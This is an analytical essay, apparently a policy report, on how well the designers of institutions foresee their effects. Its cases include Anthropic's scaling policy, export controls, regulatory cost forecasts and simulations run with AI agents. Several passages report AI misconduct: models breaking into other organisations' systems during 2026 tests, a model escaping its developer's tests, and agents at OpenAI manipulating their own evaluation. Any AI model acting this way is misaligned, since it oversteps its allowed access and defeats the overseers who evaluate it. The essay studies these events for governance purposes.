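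Campos predicted that companies would not adopt ambitious versions without government intervention and would push for weak ones, arguing that pausing was unrealistic. The laws that followed resemble the weak versions, but that doesn't show that lobbying was the reason. He also reported that forecasters and researchers he had asked put the yearly risk of human extinction from an ASL-3 system as high as 5 percent. Eighteen months without a catastrophe is weak evidence against that estimate, because even at 5 percent a year the chance of surviving that long would be 93 percent.

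The policy's defenders were worse at predicting its effects. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". According to thezvi, he also saw a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force the company to pause, and a prediction market on that question later fell to about zero. Hubinger replies that he was saying what the conditions were, not that they would never change.

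### Did people rely on the promise?

The harshest criticism in 2026 was that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it didn't keep. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, says Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation.

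Anthropic's statements support the first part of this charge, and two of its employees largely concede it. Karnofsky writes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas says the 2023 text and many employees, himself included, presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He disputes the claim about regulation because he thinks the aim was to make binding rules more likely. Nobody has shown how many people took a job, or how many officials held back from regulating, because of the promise.

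Critics complain that people now have less reason to believe the next commitment, from Anthropic or anyone else. Few of them wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would, and Habryka himself calls the old policy unworkable. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

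### Foresight, will or dependence on others

The outcome is hard to blame mainly on a failure of will, because Anthropic changed its rules before they ever required a pause. It had decided that it shouldn't pause if that situation arose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead" wouldn't help anyone. His statement is consistent with either a lack of will or a sincere belief that pausing alone was dangerous.

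Williams and Freund offer a better test by listing promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did. Their examples include minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, but Anthropic promised neither. Its rivals' behavior can't explain these omissions, although Karnofsky's general distrust of rigid commitments might.

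The pause commitment depended on what rivals did, which explains much of what happened to it. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If so, their best choice is to race regardless of what Anthropic does, and no promise or good example will change that. The designers knew about this problem in 2023, which is why METR suggested an exception. Anthropic included only a narrow version of that exception in its first policy, then advertised the pause commitment.

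The designers failed to foresee that crossing a threshold would not produce evidence strong enough to persuade others to pause too. They had some warning, since the 2023 policy called tests for biological weapons "fundamentally difficult". The pause commitment therefore failed mainly because it needed others to match it and the designers were too optimistic about how that would happen. The impression that Anthropic would pause even if others did not was a separate fault, which the company could have corrected at any time.

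### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the rewrite, OpenAI paused training and Anthropic put off its next main training run anyway, after models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

The break-ins were much harder to dispute than the biology tests had been, because outsiders could confirm that a model had got into somebody else's computers. The incidents seem to have achieved part of what Anthropic had wanted its thresholds to achieve, since by September the heads of rival companies were endorsing a slowdown, at least in principle.

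The break-ins also involved a danger that Anthropic had come to neglect in its policy. In 2023 it named cyberattacks among the catastrophic misuses it would test for. Later versions listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 dropped the references to them, as Williams and Freund observe. The break-ins fell far short of the policy's definition of a catastrophe, so they don't show that the policy failed by its own standards, but the omission does show how easily a list of triggers can leave out the next problem.

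Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. That still looks right, since the delays were short and followed accidents. He also expected a company that paused alone to look deluded and encourage its rivals. The rivals' public reaction was friendlier than he expected, although Google kept releasing models quickly.

A company could write an if-then commitment triggered by an incident. For example, it could promise that if a model escapes a test, it will stop training until engineers understand why. Such a trigger would be much easier to verify than a capability threshold. But it would be little use against the main dangers the 2023 policy addressed, because the first incident with a biological weapon could itself be a catastrophe.

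### The four questions for Anthropic's policy

1. Anthropic said that it would not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and would pause if necessary. It hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules and that the thresholds would build agreement about the risks.
2. The company built stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, eleven others published frameworks, and several laws now require them. The thresholds proved ambiguous, no government required a pause, and Anthropic replaced its own commitment with narrow conditional ones. The training delays of 2026 followed accidents.
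3. Campos predicted in 2023 that the exception for competitors would undermine the commitments and that the thresholds would be hard to verify. METR's designers had foreseen the problem of careless rivals, but they expected clearer evidence of danger and more political support than they got.
4. The policy worked where Anthropic could reach the target by itself. Higher up, it required precautions that no company could achieve alone, relied on tests that were better at ruling danger out than at proving it, and left the judgement to the company that would have had to stop.

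## What the cases share, and how typical they are

The designers in the six cases predicted the direction of their institutions' effects better than the size and timing, and they often missed important side effects. The table therefore divides the second of the four questions, what happened, into direction, size, timing and side effects. The ozone treaty and the HFC-23 credits have separate rows because their outcomes were so different.

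| Case | What the designers said | Direction | Size and timing | Side effects | Who foresaw the difference | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's electricity market | Cheap wholesale power, then lower retail prices | Right for two years, then wrong | Forecast of $25–30 per megawatt-hour, over $300 by early 2001 | Blackouts and a bankrupt utility | Many saw trouble, nobody its scale | Scarcity, withheld power, a frozen retail price |
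| Ozone treaty | Industrial countries halve CFC use by the late 1990s | Right | Faster and cheaper than forecast | Less warming, partly offset by HFCs | Negotiators expected to revise the limits | New science and cheaper substitutes |
| HFC-23 credits | Cheaper, genuine emission cuts | Right for HFC-23, uncertain for total emissions | Buyers paid far more than destruction cost | Plants adjusted output to earn credits | Schneider and colleagues, in 2004 | A baseline that plants could influence |
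| Export controls | Rivals get less computing power | Unclear in the 1990s, probably right since 2022 | Clusters beat the first limit by 1999; China's best models now trail by less than a year | More demand for Chinese chips | Auditors on clusters, hardly anyone on Washington's reversal | Clusters, redesigned and rented chips, changes of policy |
| EU AI Act | 5–15% of systems high-risk, at €100–500 million | Untested | High-risk duties start 16 months late | Companies prepared for duties that then moved | Future of Life Institute on general-purpose models, Pouget on standards | General-purpose models and late standards |
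| OpenAI's board | Mission before profit, and a board that can dismiss the chief executive | Wrong in 2023, partly right in 2025 | The dismissal lasted five days | Three directors lost their seats | Hao saw the pressure, nobody the reversal | Staff could leave together for Microsoft |
| Anthropic's policy | A pause if safeguards fall short, and others follow | Right about safeguards and imitators, wrong about pausing | ASL-3 on time, higher levels out of reach | Pressure to judge models below the threshold | Campos, in 2023 | Ambiguous tests, and rivals unlikely to pause |

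### Warnings, responses and changes of mind

In four of the six cases (the carbon credits, the export controls, the AI Act and Anthropic's policy), somebody described a central problem in writing while the designers could still act on it. In California and at OpenAI, critics saw where the danger was but did not foresee anything like what happened.

Hindsight probably inflates this count. A fairer test would score every warning about the six institutions, including false alarms such as the California grid operator's forecast of blackouts for the summer of 2001.

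The errors came more often from other people's responses than from technology. Sellers withheld power, chemical plants managed their waste to earn credits, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, and neither rivals nor governments matched Anthropic's promise. Technology explains most of the difference between expected and actual effects only for the ozone treaty, where it helped. Both technology and people's responses contributed to the errors in the export controls and the AI Act.

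In every case, the people in charge later changed their own rules. In the ozone case, the changes corrected a poor forecast. In California and the carbon market, they came too late to prevent most of the damage. In two other cases, the change was one of the biggest surprises. A later administration licensed chips that the drafters of the 2022 rules had meant to withhold, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it ever applied. Predicting a rule's effects therefore depends partly on predicting how long the people in charge will keep it.

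Designers also differ in how much control they have over everyone else. *Limiting the Unintended Consequences of Institutional Change* (Cortell and Peterson, 2001) compares the US Congress's attempts to restrain President Reagan's policy in Nicaragua with Margaret Thatcher's reforms of British industrial policy. Reagan ignored the new rules for several years because power was dispersed and custom favoured secrecy and a strong president. Congress eventually restrained him by monitoring compliance and controlling the money. Thatcher ran a much more centralised government and met fewer unintended consequences.

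Two cases can't establish much. OpenAI's board fits the argument, since it had legal authority but little control over money or computing power. The export controls complicate the argument, because the Commerce Department's central power also made its policy easy to reverse.

### How well agencies predict the effects of ordinary rules

Ordinary regulations are a better guide to how often forecasts fail than six famous cases are. American agencies have to estimate the costs of a major rule before they adopt it, and economists have occasionally checked those estimates afterward.

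*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) did this for 25 rules on pollution and workplace safety, of which 18 were American federal, four Californian and three foreign. It counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within 25 percent of it, or within the agency's own margin of error. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) applied much the same test to a newer set of case studies.

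| Sample | What agencies forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues | Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues | Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Morgenstern, federal rules | Cost | 6 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Morgenstern, federal rules | Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 2 | 6 | – |

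Among the rules the economists could judge, agencies had forecast total costs accurately for 5 of 19 in the older sample and costs accurately for none of 8 in the newer one. Most of the errors were overestimates, which counts against the suspicion that officials hide the cost of rules they want to pass. The journal version of the older study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), also supports the conventional view that agencies overestimate total costs.

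Innovation explains some of the overestimates. Officials expected power-plant scrubbers to remove 80 to 85 percent of sulphur dioxide, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent. Sometimes people took precautions. American officials estimated that a limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers had to destroy only three, because they found ways to protect their herds.

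In other cases where costs were lower than forecast, Harrington and colleagues write, "Society pays less, and it gets less." For example, a retrospective study found that industry had spent far less than forecast on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because companies hadn't fully complied.

These samples also support the pattern in the six cases that designers misjudge how others will respond. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected.

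Agencies have usually predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but of the 18 forecasts of benefits in Morgenstern's sample, at least five concerned rules with little or no detectable effect. One of these rules required egg farmers to control salmonella. A researcher compared illness from the type of salmonella found in eggs with illness from other types, before and after the rule, and couldn't exclude the possibility that it had no effect.

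The worst forecast was the EPA's for its rule requiring oil companies to blend more renewable fuel into petrol and diesel. In 2013, the price of the credits companies used to comply exceeded the agency's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent. Speculation probably inflated that figure, but typical prices were also well above the estimate. The agency had wrongly assumed that an advanced biofuel industry would develop on schedule. Of these rules, this one most resembles a rule for frontier AI, because its effects depended on technology that companies had yet to build.

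When governments spend their own money, they usually make the opposite error and underestimate the cost, as they do with railways, weapons and stadiums. Harrington and colleagues suggest the errors differ because a regulated company will complain loudly if an agency understates its costs, while an agency and its contractor both prefer to keep rising costs out of the news. If the same pattern holds for AI, officials may overstate what it costs companies to test their models and understate what it costs the government to build its own testing laboratory.

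There is some evidence that agencies learn. Harrington and colleagues report that officials overestimated the amount of pollution removed for four of five federal rules from before 1981, but were accurate for seven of the thirteen later rules. The officials' forecasts of cost per unit did not improve.

None of these samples is random. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts to suggest rules and could use only those that somebody had studied afterwards. Eight of their 25 rules relied on markets or charges, which are rare in practice, and agencies overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. Morgenstern's project was meant to examine whole classes of rules, but the data didn't exist, so its cases were chosen from researchers' proposals. Five of its six overestimates of cost come from a single study of household appliances. Fraas and colleagues add that power plants dominate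 the literature because they report unusually detailed data, and that few studies measure a rule's total cost.

Even so, these rules are a useful check on the six famous cases, because nobody picked the rules for having ended in disaster. Spectacular failure looks rare among ordinary rules, but forecasts of the size of their effects are usually off by more than a quarter.

### When experts predict policy trials

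Forecasts are easier to score in randomised trials, where researchers apply a policy to some people and not to others. Anyone who made a forecast beforehand can compare it with the measured difference between the two groups.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two large American "nudge units". These units test small changes to letters, forms and reminders to get more people to do something such as apply for a benefit. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did so by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, mainly because journals had favoured striking results from small samples. An official who relied on the journals would have expected about six times the real effect. DellaVigna and Linos also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the average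 for the nudge units. Most overestimated it, although people who had run many such trials came closer.

Katherine Milkman and colleagues have run several "megastudies", which test many ideas at once on the same population. In one, published in 2021, scientists designed 54 programmes to get more than 60,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Nearly half of the programmes worked while they lasted. The researchers then asked outside judges, including professors of public health and practitioners of behavioural science, to predict the results. Their predictions barely correlated with what happened and overstated the benefits about ninefold. In a later study of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, neither experts nor the public picked the most effective message, which told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them.

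Experts sometimes do much better. In a 2018 study, DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people online to press two keys as fast as they could, under different incentives, and asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work under each. The average predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The academics knew a large literature on such incentives, while the gym programmes differed in small ways that nobody had tested side by side. Designers of a new regime may be better placed than the gym judges in one respect, because they often choose between options that differ a lot.

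In most other respects, though, the results of these trials are easier to predict than the effects of AI rules. A text message has one main purpose, and researchers know within weeks whether it worked. The designers had run similar trials before, and reminders seldom backfire. Above all, patients don't respond to a reminder the way frontier developers respond to rules, by watching one another, hiring lobbyists and reorganizing to fall outside them. There are also so few frontier developers that one company's reaction can decide the result. If experts overestimate the effect of a reminder, their estimates for a new licensing regime deserve even less trust.

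### Revision powers and expiry dates

Designers who can't predict well can try to depend less on prediction. The simplest way is to give somebody the power to change a rule quickly. The ozone treaty's adjustment clause is the best example of this working, but results elsewhere are mixed. The European Commission has not used its power to change the AI Act's compute threshold, and American officials have used theirs to loosen chip controls as well as to tighten them.

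Such powers also make it harder for companies to plan, and give them a reason to lobby whoever holds them. A designer who fears that the rule will weaken can make it harder to loosen than to tighten, but then the rule will be hard to correct if it was too strict to begin with.

A rule can also adjust automatically. The EPA relaxed its renewable fuel requirements only after a delay that cost drivers and refiners money and benefited makers of ethanol and biodiesel. Morgenstern suggests a "safety valve", which would relax such a requirement automatically under stated market conditions. Companies would know the formula in advance, and nobody would have to persuade an official to act. A suitable trigger is harder to find for AI, because there is no public measure of how dangerous a model is comparable to the price of a fuel credit.

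An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule unless legislators renew it. Legislators often renew rules without much thought. Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after four years, then made fourteen of them permanent. Other rules lapse when they lose political support, whatever the evidence. Congress let the federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004, ten years after passing it.

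Many American states adopted sunset laws for whole agencies in the late 1970s. About a dozen later repealed or suspended them because the reviews were laborious and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent staff, and has abolished about forty agencies. That suggests an expiry date works better when someone is assigned to review the rule before it expires.

Expiry dates can be expensive for industries that invest over long periods. Congress let a tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and new installations fell by between 73 and 93 percent in the year after each lapse. Part of each drop came from developers rushing to finish before the deadline, but a manufacturer still can't easily keep a factory and its workers through such swings. Similarly, if an AI safety rule had an expiry date, a developer might put off costly security work in the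 hope that the rule would lapse.

### Required reviews and trial schemes

A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule but does not make the rule expire. Such clauses are easy to adopt, but the results are mostly poor. American law requires agencies to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses within ten years of issuing them. Every administration since President Carter's has also urged agencies to re-examine old rules, according to Fraas and colleagues, but the reviews rarely compare actual costs and benefits with the forecast. Harrington and colleagues point out that an agency has little to gain from such work, which takes staff time and may embarrass the agency.

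Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review that the deeper reason is institutions' preference for stability. Because agreement on a rule is hard to reach, institutions tend to keep it even when new evidence suggests a change. Learning from experience also requires data, which officials often have to start collecting before the rule takes effect. Morgenstern therefore recommends that agencies decide at the outset what they will measure and when, and which unregulated group they will use for comparison. Agencies regulating frontier AI will seldom have such a group.

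In a trial scheme, officials try a rule temporarily before they commit to it. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, then mostly returned when the trial ended. Many residents had opposed the charge, but after seeing it work, voters narrowly chose to keep it. The trial overcame much of Elster's objection because it applied to the whole city, but seven months was too short to show how the charge would affect where people choose to live in ten years.

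Regulatory "sandboxes" are narrower, letting selected companies try new products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and researchers found that companies that entered it raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards. That finding doesn't show whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules. The AI Act also requires EU countries to set up sandboxes. Companies may use them to win special treatment, and a company under close supervision is likely to behave better than it would otherwise.

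Running a trial also doesn't guarantee that anybody will use the result. DellaVigna, Linos and Woojin Kim followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials with a nudge unit. The cities adopted the tested change after only 27 percent of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

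### Regulatory markets

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments can't write detailed rules for AI because most of the knowledge they need is inside private companies and the science of testing models barely exists. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation instead:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
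2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete to develop tests and requirements that will achieve the outcome.
3. Every AI developer has to choose one of them and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks whether each private regulator's methods achieve the outcome, and suspends or withdraws its licence if they don't.

Under this scheme, legislators need to know what they want but not how to get it. Competition should reward private regulators that find cheaper and better methods, and investors could fund research that a government agency couldn't afford.

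Nobody has tried a full regulatory market. Hadfield's closest precedent is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities dealers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA shows that a government can supervise a private regulator. But it has no competitors, and the commission approves its rules instead of measuring outcomes, so it lacks the features that are supposed to make a regulatory market innovative. Hadfield notes that some scholars think FINRA has become too much like a government body.

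Developers might choose whichever private regulator has the weakest requirements. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets loses its licence and all its customers. She thinks private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones, which face pressure from politicians and industry and often know less than the companies they oversee.

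The record of private inspectors is less reassuring. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies recognised by American regulators competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that it gave its top rating in 2006.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Normally, factories there picked and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, but independent checks found that 59 percent did. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants polluted less. Adopting the whole remedy in a regulatory market would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield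 relies on to produce innovation, but random rechecks would be easier to add.

Hadfield says that the model depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. This seems feasible for outcomes that occur often, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, but it is much harder for rare catastrophes. Suppose the developers under a careful private regulator have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and those under a careless one have a 3 percent chance. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 74 percent chance. The government would most likely see two clean records and renew both licences. To tell the regulators apart, it would have to judge them by their test results, which requires the expertise it was trying to do without.

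Hadfield also supports a much simpler measure, a confidential national register of frontier models. Before releasing a model, a developer would tell the government how it was trained and tested and what risks the developer knows about. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could stop its sale quickly by suspending the registration. Legislators wouldn't need to know in advance which models were dangerous. But a register tied to release might not cover a model that escapes from a developer's own tests, as happened in 2026.

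### Testing a design before anyone adopts it

Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that policymakers state which assumptions an AI policy depends on and war-game its worst outcomes. In a policy wargame, people play the companies, governments and other actors that a rule would affect, and each player pursues their actor's interests. This method is suited to finding the most common failure in the six cases, because a player acting as a power company will look for ways to profit from the rules.

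The best evidence that role-playing helps people predict outcomes comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. He gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including industrial disputes and a hostile takeover, and asked them to choose what happened from a list. In results published in 2005, students who acted out the conflicts reached the real outcome about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for game theorists who only read the descriptions and 28 percent for guessing. Eight conflicts are a small sample. Most also involved few parties and a single decision, while a frontier AI law involves more parties and has no list of possible outcomes to choose from.

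A good exercise is also useless if nobody acts on its findings. In 2019 American officials rehearsed their response to an imagined flu pandemic that began in China. They found that agencies didn't know who was in charge and that states would struggle to get supplies. The same problems appeared when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. In a large military exercise in 2002, the officer playing the enemy sank much of the simulated American fleet. The organisers then restored the fleet and restricted what he could do.

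Laboratory tests have a better record when the rules tightly limit what people can do. Before the successful American spectrum auctions of 1994, researchers at Caltech tested the software and paid volunteers to bid under the proposed rules. A laboratory can reproduce an auction fairly closely because bidders can do little except bid, both in the laboratory and in the real auction.

Researchers have recently begun to replace the volunteers with AI models. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when OpenAI trained the model. GPT-4 tended to overstate the size of effects, however, and did less well on large field trials. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and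 built an AI agent to imitate each one. The agents matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

These are real validations, but only of survey answers, and they don't show that an AI model can predict how Nvidia will respond to an export limit. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found broad agreement, but important differences in how aggressively the models and experts acted. Because the crisis was fictional, nobody can say which group was closer to what governments would do. In a 2025 review of social simulations using language models, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many researchers judged their simulations mainly by whether the behaviour looked believable.

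Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, has since proposed a more rigorous use of AI agents. Researchers would put matched groups of agents under different rules, keeping the models, tasks and resources as similar as possible. They could repeat each trial many times and vary several rules at once to see how the rules interact. They can't do this with countries, because a country's institutions change along with its people and history.

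Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing by AI agents. Agents in one group might have to review other agents' papers before submitting their own, while those in another group review voluntarily. Researchers would measure what each group achieves, including how many planted errors it catches, and separately whether it stays within its authorised goals. Törnberg expects agents to look for loopholes, for example by trading favourable reviews, and wants experiments to test for this deliberately. He has built a journal called MoltJournal, with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions, to show how such an institution could work. He has not yet reported any results from it.

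This approach has a clear advantage over other simulations when the rules govern AI agents, because the test subjects are the same kind of thing as the agents the rules will apply to. Even then, a result may not last, since a new model could respond differently to the same rules. A thousand copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent subjects. Agents may also behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test. Törnberg's paper opens with the agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation but instead organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation.

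For rules that govern companies and states, agents would only be stand-ins, so researchers would first have to show that the agents respond as the real actors do. They could test this on past regulations by giving agents the rules of California's electricity market or the HFC-23 credits, with names and dates removed, and seeing whether the agents withhold power or produce extra waste gas. The agents might still recognise the cases from their training data, so new rules would be a better test. Researchers could publish a simulation's predictions before a law takes effect and compare them with the law's actual effects a few years later.
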